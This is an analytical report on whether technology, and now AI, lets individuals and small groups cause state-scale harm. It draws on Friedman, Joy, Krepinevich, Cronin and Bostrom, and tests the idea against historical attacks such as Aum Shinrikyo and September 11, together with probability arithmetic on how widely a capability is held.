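# Superempowered individuals and the blurring line between states and non-state actors

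## The origin of the idea and the argument it makes

A superempowered individual is a person, or a cell of a few people, able to cause harm on a scale that once took a state. The argument is that technology is making such people more common, and that artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding this up. If that is right, governments can no longer assume that only other governments can threaten their survival. Much of security policy, from nuclear deterrence to arms-control treaties, rests on that assumption.

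The idea predates today's AI. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", attacked Americans with home-made bombs for 17 years. In 1995, the last year of his campaign, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times attributed the danger to the "marriage" of hatred to sophisticated technique. Over the next sixteen years, a newspaper columnist, a computer scientist and a defence analyst each developed the idea and gave a different account of what had changed.

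### Friedman: individuals against states

The term "superempowered individual" comes from the columnist Thomas Friedman, whose book on globalization, *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), compared the Cold War with the order that replaced it. The Cold War system consisted of nation-states, with two superpowers at its centre. Friedman argued that the new system rested on three balances: between states, between states and financial markets, and between states and individuals. The last was the newest. Globalization had removed many of the barriers to people's movement and reach and had connected the world through networks. A person could now act internationally without going through a government, a company or any other institution.

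Friedman described some super-empowered individuals as angry and others as "quite wonderful". Jody Williams won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for a campaign to ban landmines, which she ran against the opposition of the major powers by organising 1,000 groups on six continents, largely over email. Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund run by a few people in Connecticut, built up financial bets larger than China's foreign reserves without the US government knowing. Osama bin Laden, a Saudi millionaire with his own network, declared war on the United States. All three cases had wide reach and involved an organisation or a network, but only bin Laden's involved killing. Friedman's category is therefore much looser than the one that later writers on mass harm needed.

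The American response struck Friedman as much as the attacks did. In a speech of October 1999, which Beckett (2001) excerpted in a mailing-list post titled *super-empowered*, he dwelt on the 66 cruise missiles, each costing a million dollars, that the United States had fired at bin Laden after the bombing of two of its embassies in East Africa. A superpower had used weapons against one man that it would use against a country. Friedman then turned to Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. He said that neither Yousef nor bin Laden would ever be a superpower, but that it was frightening how many people could now be like them. This concern with the number of such people, rather than with particular men, has been central to the argument ever since.

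Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Friedman (2001) argued that the hijackers were super-empowered by their skill in using the networks and technology of the society they hated. They had no cruise missiles, so they used airliners as missiles. Attackers of this kind need to build very little, because an advanced society already builds and runs the technology they use as weapons. Friedman also wrote that Americans would never penetrate small groups held together by family ties. He thought only the attackers' own societies could penetrate and deter them, and even they could not do so consistently.

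### Joy: mass destruction from knowledge

Whereas Friedman wrote about reach, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about weapons in *Why the future doesn't need us*. The essay, published in *Wired* magazine, opens with a conversation about intelligent robots and later compares the new technologies with the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, which had been hard to make. Joy wrote that building a nuclear weapon required, "at least for a time", raw materials so rare that they were in effect unavailable, as well as information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to need large-scale activity. A state can meet such requirements, but a private person almost never can.

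He then named three technologies that he expected to pass through it: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) and robotics. They would need no large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Knowledge is much harder to guard than uranium because nobody has to mine or refine it, anyone can copy it for free, and nobody can take it back once it is out.

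Joy also thought the three technologies were more dangerous because they can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, while an engineered organism can multiply after its release, so the harm no longer depends on how much the attacker can make. Joy knew this pattern from computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disabled a machine or took down a network, but in biology the damage would be physical. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people in 17 years, and Joy remarked that the world was lucky he had trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist. With the same motive and that other training, he could have killed far more people.

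Government laboratories had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely for military use, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, and the same work was useful for both medicine and attack. Joy saw that this would make the usual methods of arms control ineffective. Inspectors could tell civilian nuclear work from military work reasonably well, and nuclear tests release radioactivity that can be detected. They had no comparable way to tell a dangerous genetics laboratory from an ordinary one.

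Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that humanity would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His preferred precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the United States reasoned that creating these weapons would take enormous effort but copying them would be easy, so an American programme would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. He admitted that verifying relinquishment across whole commercial industries would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

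Attackers are only one concern of Joy's essay, much of which is about accidents and machines that displace humanity. In the best-known reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused Joy of technological determinism, which means predicting the future from a technology while ignoring the society around it. They also doubted that the fear was new. In 1940 a physicist named R. M. Langer had predicted uranium-powered homes and cars, and even he foresaw trouble if the uranium reached "eccentrics and criminals". Cost, politics, technical difficulty and public protest kept those homes and cars from being built. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and regulators stopped them in much of the world.

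This reply weakens Joy's forecasts more than his distinction between kinds of weapon. Household reactors and modified crops needed millions of willing buyers and government permission. An attacker needs neither, only tools that legitimate users have already made common. But society still has some influence over which tools become common, and on that point Brown and Duguid are closer to Joy than their tone suggests.

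### Krepinevich: the military version

By 2011 the idea had reached defence planning. In *Get Ready for the Democratization of Destruction*, Andrew Krepinevich (2011) surveyed how the United States was losing its military lead. Krepinevich ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, and most of his article is about states. It covers China's guided missiles, Iran's cheaper imitations of them, and the prospect of more nuclear powers in the Middle East. He added that small groups are the far end of the same process, in which weapons technology spreads from the leading power to its rivals, then to weaker states, and then to non-state organisations.

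Krepinevich's main example was Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In its 2006 war with Israel, it fired more than 4,000 rockets, shells and missiles, nearly all unguided, and at least 300,000 Israelis had to leave their homes. Krepinevich expected guided versions to follow. But Hezbollah is a large organisation with a state sponsor, and he reserved the phrase "democratization of destruction" for advances in hacking and biotechnology that would rapidly increase the destructive power of small groups. Time magazine described the change as weapons that had once gone only to "wholesale buyers", meaning nation-states, now reaching everyone else.

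Krepinevich also wrote that it was hard to know whom to blame for a cyberattack, because methods for tracing one to its source were "neither swift nor foolproof". He had in mind foreign governments that might already have hidden malicious code in the American power grid. The difficulty therefore applies to states as well as individuals, and does not by itself distinguish the two.

### The idea meets AI

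None of these writers had seen a machine that could supply expert knowledge on request. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, revived Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and three months later Friedman returned to the subject. His column *Anthropic's Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026) discussed Anthropic's decision to give a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 40 companies. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Breaking into major infrastructure had been difficult and expensive work done by specialists and intelligence agencies. Friedman wrote that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation would be able to do it. Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft whom Friedman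 consulted, predicted "the complete democratization of cyberattack capabilities".

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risks now also treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

### The terms

In this report, Krepinevich's phrase "the democratization of destruction" means the spread of highly destructive capability from states to small groups and individuals. The minimum group size is the smallest number of people who could cause a given level of harm with the technology available at the time. If an attack requires 500 specialists in one decade and five in the next, its minimum group size has fallen by a factor of 100.

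Under the usual legal definition, from the *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. None of these criteria concerns the power to destroy, and Iceland qualifies without having an army. The sociologist Max Weber, by contrast, defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force.

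A non-state actor is a person or organisation that acts in politics or conflict without being part of a government, such as Hezbollah or a lone hacker with a political cause. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The Council needed a precise definition of the term because most earlier treaties dealt only with what states do. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition depends on authority rather than employment, so it includes a government scientist who steals a pathogen for private revenge.

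Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing what the attacker expects to gain or lose, and it takes two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a nuclear power promises to strike back at anyone who strikes first. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares it to protecting a parked car, where a camera or an anti-theft device leads the thief to look for an easier target.

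Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. In Friedman's account of the 1993 bombing, the FBI got its lead when one of the plotters went back to the rental agency to reclaim the $400 deposit on the truck.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. If a beginner can complete two steps of a ten-step laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and five with a model's help, the uplift is three steps. A model that only repeats what a library already offers gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

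### The argument

Friedman, Joy and Krepinevich each supplied parts of the following argument, and none of them set it out in this form.

1. The minimum group size for mass harm is falling, and AI speeds the fall.
2. If enough people hold the capability, someone will use it.
3. Governments cannot deter such people.
4. Governments cannot identify them in time.

The conclusion of the argument is that a capability for mass harm is more dangerous when it spreads to non-state actors than when only a few states have it, so governments and developers should restrict access to it.

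The points about the shrinking group and the growing pool of people are meant to show that an attack will come. The claims about deterrence and identification are meant to explain why governments could not prevent it as they have so far prevented nuclear war with each other.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. AI might explain a weapon perfectly and still leave a small group unable to build it. A capability might spread to thousands of people without any of them wanting to use it. An attacker who does not fear prison might still give up when faced with a well-defended target. The police might find a plotter early enough that it doesn't matter whether threats would have deterred him. But deterrence by punishment works only on people who expect to be caught, so better attribution would weaken both the claim that governments cannot deter these attackers and the claim that they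 cannot find them.

Even if we accept every premise, the conclusion requires two further steps. Because it compares non-state actors with states, it assumes that the few states with the capability will restrain themselves. It also moves from a danger to a remedy, and people who agree about the danger have proposed quite different remedies. Joy wanted certain research to stop everywhere, including in government laboratories. Mundie, in Friedman's 2026 column, would let only the most responsible governments and companies have the strongest models while software makers repair their products. Friedman wanted the United States and China to cooperate on keeping such tools from bad actors.

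The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access to AI through export controls and limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and could draw money and attention away from repairing the weak systems that make AI-assisted hacking so dangerous.

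## Who counts as superempowered, tested on past attacks

Friedman's examples of superempowered people included a campaigner against landmines and an investment fund. The label needs tightening before anyone can say whether such people are becoming more common. Four tests help:

1. Scale. How much harm can the actor do? A thousand deaths from one attack is an arbitrary but workable line for harm that once took a state.
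2. Numbers. How many people does it take, including those who plan, pay and build?
3. Independence. Does a state supply the means? If so, other governments can put pressure on that state, and the attack is partly an ordinary matter between states.
4. Source of the harm. Does the harm come from the actor's own capability, or from striking a fragile system at the right point?

The claim that the minimum group size is falling is about attackers' capability, so the source of the harm matters. If trains now carry ten times as many passengers as they did a century ago, a man who crashes one by unbolting a rail can kill more people than a saboteur could then, with the same spanner and no more skill. Watching the track would be a better response than restricting spanners.

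### Princip and the September 11 hijackers

On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb named Gavrilo Princip shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife, Sophie. Within weeks, most of Europe's great powers were fighting a war that would kill some nine million soldiers and millions of civilians. If we count consequences alone, Princip may be the most superempowered individual in history.

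Princip had very little capability: six fellow conspirators, a pistol and a good deal of luck. Another conspirator had thrown a bomb at the archduke that morning without hurting him, and Princip got his chance when the driver took a wrong turn and stopped near him. The weapons came from Serbian officers, though historians still argue about how much Serbia's government knew. Princip killed two people himself, and armies killed the rest of the war's dead because of alliances and mobilisation plans he had no part in making. In 1898 an Italian anarchist with about as much capability had stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria to death in Geneva, and no war followed.

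So Princip fails the tests of scale and independence, and nearly all the harm came from the system he attacked. Counting him as superempowered would mean also counting every assassin who might have started a war.

The September 11 hijackers are harder to classify. Nineteen men killed 2,977 people in one morning. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, and the preparation took about two and a half years. Al-Qaeda chose, trained and paid the men. The Taliban government of Afghanistan sheltered al-Qaeda but didn't supply the means of attack. Of the five cases, only this one clearly passes the test of scale, and it comes close to passing the test of numbers.

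But the destructive power came from the airliners, as Friedman noticed at the time. The hijackers brought knives, flight training and a willingness to die. They also relied on the cooperation of crews and passengers, who expected hijackers to land and negotiate. On the fourth plane, passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in Pennsylvania instead of reaching its target. The method lost much of its power that same morning, without any new law or technology, because people had learned of it, whereas learning of an engineered disease would not make it harmless.

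### Dynamite, Kaczynski and "lethal empowerment"

The dynamite bombers of the late nineteenth century had a capability that was much more their own. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and revolutionaries soon began using it as a weapon. In February 1880 Stepan Khalturin, a carpenter working in the Winter Palace in St Petersburg, smuggled dynamite into the cellar a little at a time and set it off under the dining room. He killed 11 people, but Tsar Alexander II, who was late for dinner, survived. In 1894 the anarchist Émile Henry threw a bomb into a Paris café, killing one person and wounding about twenty.

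These men needed few helpers and no state armed them, so they meet the tests for numbers and independence. Their attacks were about a hundred times too small to meet the test for scale.

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin gives the fullest account of how such technologies reach violent people, a process she calls "lethal empowerment". She thinks states are also becoming more powerful, but ordinary people are narrowing the gap. She distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. According to the review in Small Wars Journal, social, political or economic forces restrict access to the new technology in a closed revolution, as with nuclear weapons. In an open revolution, anyone can buy the technology and experiment with it.

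Cronin's main historical examples of open revolutions are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. She argues that violent groups rarely adopt the most advanced technology available, preferring things that are cheap, simple to use, effective, and easy to carry and hide. Having many legitimate uses also helps a technology spread to these groups, because somebody else will pay to manufacture and distribute it. Dynamite was so useful to industry that production spread around the world, and Cronin found that attacks followed the spread of factories, according to the review in History News Network. Successful bombings attracted more people to anarchism, which led to more bombings and better tactics. The AK-47 spread once factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China were making it, and diffusion mattered as much as invention, according to the review in War on the Rocks.

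Cronin's theory is good at predicting how many people will use a weapon, but weaker at predicting how much harm any one of them can do. AK-47s have killed an enormous number of people, but in the hands of an enormous number of gunmen. For each of Cronin's newer examples, which include robotics, 3D printing and AI, we have to ask separately whether it arms more people or makes each person deadlier.

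Theodore Kaczynski's attacks show how little harm a very capable person could do alone. He built 16 bombs in a Montana cabin without electricity, using his own skills and hardly any money, with no help from other people or a state. The bombs killed three people and injured 23, so he falls far short on scale, the only test he fails. His political reach was greater than the death toll suggests. In September 1995 the Washington Post printed his 35,000-word essay after he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it.

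### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was the private group of the twentieth century best placed to do what Joy feared. It had money, land, trained scientists and a leader who wanted mass death. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the most detailed study of its weapons work, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). The study relied on years of interviews and letters with former members, several of them on death row. Bleek points out in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme before then. The police had concentrated on the chemical attacks, which had killed people.

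Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, renamed himself Shoko Asahara and began to preach that the world was heading for destruction. The group had about 1,300 members in July 1987, 4,000 by the end of 1989 and, according to Bleek, 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Recruits who took vows handed over everything they owned. By the end of 1989 Asahara's followers had murdered several people, including a lawyer investigating the group, his wife and their one-year-old son.

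In February 1990 Asahara and his followers stood for parliament. They spent about $7 million, and he received 1,783 votes. He concluded that the public was not worth saving and ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known.

Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses as a graduate student in Kyoto, ran the biological programme. Over several months in 1990 the group brewed up to 450 tonnes of liquid, by Danzig and colleagues' estimate. Members sprayed it from trucks 20 to 40 times, at targets that included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed the attacks. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

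That October the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. Endo started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. He had a harmless strain of the kind vets use in vaccines. Two senior members told Danzig's team that everyone involved knew this, but wrongly believed Endo had made the strain lethal by "genetic engineering". In the summer of 1993 the group pumped the liquid from its building in a Tokyo neighbourhood through a home-made sprayer, which spouted "like a whale", according to Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again the release harmed no people. Police took samples, which weren't tested until after the subway attack two years later.

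The chemical programme went much better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, read the published literature and produced 10 to 20 grams of sarin within about a month of setting up his equipment in 1993. Asahara's lieutenants then told him to make 70 tonnes. They set up a dedicated factory, which about 100 members helped to build and run. The United Nations later valued it at about $30 million, but it never produced any sarin, and all the sarin Aum used came from a laboratory.

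The early sarin attacks failed too. In December 1993 the truck carrying the agent caught fire, and one of the attackers survived only because he received an antidote. Six months later, in Matsumoto, the group used a better truck to attack three judges who were about to rule against it in a property case. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight of their neighbours.

On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and the group destroyed its stock. In March its leaders learned that a police raid was coming. Tsuchiya and the others hurriedly made a new batch, about half as pure as the sarin used at Matsumoto, and on 20 March five men carried it onto subway trains in plastic bags. They pierced 8 of the 11 bags. Thirteen people died and more than 6,000 sought treatment, although Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred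 had severe physical injuries.

Aum shopped for military equipment in Russia, but Danzig's team found no evidence that Russia contributed to its sarin method, so Aum counts as independent. The group was not small, though, and after spending five years and tens of millions of dollars it had killed about two dozen people with chemical weapons and nobody with biological ones.

### Tacit knowledge and organisation

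Joy had written that "knowledge alone" would be enough for the new weapons. Endo had access to the scientific literature but still failed. Danzig and colleagues' explanation begins with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A competent chemist can learn to make a new compound largely from publications, but growing an unfamiliar organism, and keeping it alive and dangerous, is more like a craft. At the launch of the study, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

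Endo was trained to work with viruses, but he was working with bacteria. A government or a company would have hired somebody else, but Aum could not advertise, so it gave the job to whichever trusted member seemed closest to qualified. Endo owed his rank more to his religious standing and fundraising than to his science. Tsuchiya was a much better scientist, but he was so junior that his superiors overruled him and made him use a worse method to produce sarin. Secrecy also made it hard to learn from mistakes. When a biological attack failed, Endo blamed the sprayer and others blamed the bacteria, and nobody could call in an outside expert to settle it.

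Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues that these problems are general. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a set of extracts from her 2014 book, gives her figures for what biological programmes cost and achieved. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over sixty years and never got its engineered pathogens past the exploratory stage. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years on a small arsenal of half a dozen agents. After twenty years of work, Iraq had bombs that would have destroyed most of their own contents. She puts Aum's biological effort at six years and about $10 million.

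She explains this record partly by tacit knowledge and partly by what she calls communal knowledge, which is spread across a team so that no member has all of it. One scientist knows the organism and another the equipment, and the project works only if they talk constantly. Skill with one organism does not carry over reliably to the next, and each increase in the quantity produced brings new problems. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she wrote that secrecy makes all of this worse because it stops knowledge from circulating. This is a problem for a terrorist cell, which has to be secret and has few people to learn from.

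If she is right, Joy was wrong about how easily this knowledge spreads, because it depends on years of laboratory experience that can't be copied like a paper. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, fit her view, since the FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced scientist at a US Army laboratory.

Her argument has two limits. First, the state programmes wanted weapons that would survive storage and work reliably in war, which is harder than what a terrorist needs, since a terrorist might be satisfied with one crude release. Second, the argument describes the technology of its time. The *Notes* warmly recommend the book but question its optimism that future biotechnology will not remove these barriers.

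Aum is also a poor measure of how high the barriers are. Bleek calls its failure overdetermined because it probably never had a dangerous organism and, if it had obtained one, would probably have failed to grow or spread it. We can learn little from a group that fails at every stage about which stage would stop a competent one. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure as a sign that the requirements for mass-casualty bioterrorism are high. The same failures worried Danzig and colleagues more, because Aum kept trying, corrected some of its mistakes and eventually found a weapon that worked. Nakagawa told them that Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. They compare this to Russian roulette, in which one empty chamber is no evidence that the next is empty.

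Both readings seem right to me about different things, and the difference is how much time a group has. Aum had five years in a country whose police hardly investigated it.

### Has the minimum group size fallen?

The five cases compare as follows. The dynamite row uses Khalturin's bomb.

| Case | Direct deaths | People | Money and time | Did a state supply the means? | Main source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
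| Princip, 1914 | 2 | 7 in Sarajevo, plus suppliers | Little money, a few months | Serbian officers supplied weapons | The European alliance system |
| Winter Palace, 1880 | 11 | 1 inside, a small cell outside | Little money, some months | No | Own capability |
| Kaczynski, 1978–95 | 3 | 1 | Little money, 17 years | No | Own capability |
| Aum, Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 | 5 attackers with 5 drivers, about 100 at the factory | About $30 million for the factory, under 2 years from first sarin | No | Own capability |
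| September 11, 2001 | 2,977 | 19, plus planners | $400,000–500,000, about 2.5 years | No, though the Taliban gave shelter | Airliners and the habit of cooperating with hijackers |

Nobody in the table passes all four tests. The attackers with the most capability of their own killed few people, while those who did the most harm relied on the power of something larger than themselves.

Whether the minimum group size has fallen depends on the level of harm. One person could already kill dozens in 1927, when a man with explosives killed more than 40 people, most of them children, at a school in Bath, Michigan. By the turn of the century, one or two people could kill a hundred or two hundred. Two men were behind the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, and in 2003 one arsonist with petrol killed 192 people on the subway in Daegu, South Korea. The Daegu fire killed nearly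 fifteen times as many people as Aum's nerve agent attack in Tokyo, in large part because the train interiors burned quickly and a second train pulled in beside the fire.

The nineteen September 11 hijackers and the organisation behind them are still, 25 years later, the smallest group on record to have killed thousands of people. No private group of any size has killed a million.

This is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because the minimum group size depends on what people could do, and past attacks show only what they tried. A successful attack by two men shows that the minimum is at most two, but Aum's failure with hundreds of people doesn't show that success takes more people than that, since a better-run group of twenty might have succeeded. Within Aum, one chemist with a few helpers could make enough sarin to kill, but a hundred people with a factory could not make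 it by the tonne. Past attacks therefore show that the minimum fell for lower levels of harm, mostly by 2003, but they don't show that it fell for the level of harm that once took a state.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker $400, for charity, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause one incident with at least a million casualties in the space of six months, beginning by the end of 2020. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. According to Ostertag (2020), Rees reasoned that biological research had become so powerful and so widely practised that a catastrophe was inevitable, whether through malice or by accident.

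Pinker argued from the base rate. The only successful bioterror attacks he could find were a religious group's salmonella poisoning of 751 people in Oregon in 1984, which killed no one, and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five. A million casualties would be several orders of magnitude more.

Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties within the period, so the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Rees (2021) returned to the wager in June 2021, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, and UnHerd reported that it had expired without a settlement. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote that they would settle at the end of the month. He expected Rees to have to pay and thought that would be the wrong result. Former members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the virus's origin wrote in *Nature* in 2026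 (republished by UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska) that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but that there can be no certainty yet.

Who paid hardly matters to the argument about superempowered individuals, because "bioerror" covers accidents, including those in government laboratories. If Covid did leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, that would be a strong reason to worry about laboratory safety, but it would not show that a private person can kill millions on purpose.

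Other forecasters predicted a deliberate attack but were wrong about the timing. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after the Tokyo attack, several prominent figures, including the political scientist Graham Allison, expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, Adalja (2015) calls that prediction dire and traces it to a standard account, which he had often given in his own lectures, that simpler techniques and easily available organisms make biological weapons ever more likely.

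The 26 years without Joy's catastrophe make a high annual risk hard to believe, but they don't rule out a lower one. If the chance of a private group causing mass death with a biological weapon had been 10% in every year since his essay, the chance of seeing no such attack by now would be 0.9 to the power of 26, or about 6%. At 3% a year it would be 45%, and at 1% it would be 77%, so the record is barely enough to distinguish between those two risks. Even a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year.

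The calculation also assumes that the risk was constant. Joy and Rees both argued that it would grow as the tools improved and spread. If they are right, the quiet years around 2005 are poor evidence about the risk in 2026.

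## Why wide access matters even if almost nobody wants mass harm

The spread of a dangerous tool can raise the risk of an attack even if nobody becomes more violent. A group of a hundred people who have the tool may include no one who wants to kill with it, but a group of a hundred million probably includes someone who does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a general claim about technology on this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

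### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has invented such a technology yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy, and it could not be un-invented if somebody did.

Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", changes one fact of physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. People would have been no worse than they really were in 1933, but many more of them could have built a bomb. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them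 why. If the American government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden them. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and the police execute anyone caught with forbidden materials.

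The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

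1. Governments have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, but a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

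A technology can be a black ball of this kind without letting one person end civilisation. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If five such people could make a disease that kills billions in the same time, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

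Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His solution, far more surveillance and stronger global governance, is much more controversial than his account of the problem.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the diagnosis too. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that many people in technology were warning that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking, but that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried that policy made with extreme cases in mind tends to be bad. The historical record mostly supports Hanson on the largest harms. But Bostrom's claim could be true without a trend, because a single discovery could make mass killing easy, and the data would stay flat until then.

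### The arithmetic of access

Bostrom writes that his conclusion almost follows from the law of large numbers, but he doesn't do the sum. It is short:

expected attacks per year = holders × share who try each year × chance that a try succeeds

Suppose that one in a million people with the capability to cause mass harm tries to do so each year, and that 1% of attempts succeed. There would then be, on average, one successful attack every 100,000 years if a thousand people had the capability, and one every year if a hundred million did.

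An average of one attack a year still leaves some years with none. Here, each holder has a 99.999999% chance of not carrying out a successful attack in a given year. Raising that figure to the power of 100 million gives about a 37% chance that none of them does, so the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. More generally, if people act independently and each one's chance is tiny, the chance of at least one attack is about 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of attacks and e is about 2.718.

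| Holders | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

These values are illustrations, not estimates. The number of people who hold a capability affects the risk as much as either of the other two terms, so giving it to ten times as many people adds as much risk as making every attempt ten times as likely to succeed.

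A capability can still be dangerous when few actors hold it. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the expected number of wars would be 0.09 a year, the same as the table's figure for attacks by nine million holders. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that give powerful governments a strong reason to attack, for example by letting whoever strikes first escape retaliation.

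The physician John Sotos published a version of this calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He was interested in why we see no sign of other civilisations among so many stars (the Fermi paradox). In his model, E people are able to end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E×y), and its median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P). If 10,000 people had the power and each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of using it, the median would be 70 years. With a million such people, it would be less than nine months.

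Sotos used counts of published research to estimate how many people might gain the power to destroy their civilisation through biotechnology. Even with optimistic assumptions about those people's psychology, he found that a civilisation's median survival time was decades to centuries. Half of the surviving civilisations are lost in each median lifetime, so only about one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 such lifetimes. That would explain why we haven't detected other civilisations, if every civilisation develops biotechnology before it spreads to other stars.

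Sotos assumes that people act independently, that P never changes and that everyone who tries succeeds. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, given that Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed. A success rate of 1% would multiply the median survival time by a hundred.

### Amodei on ability and motive

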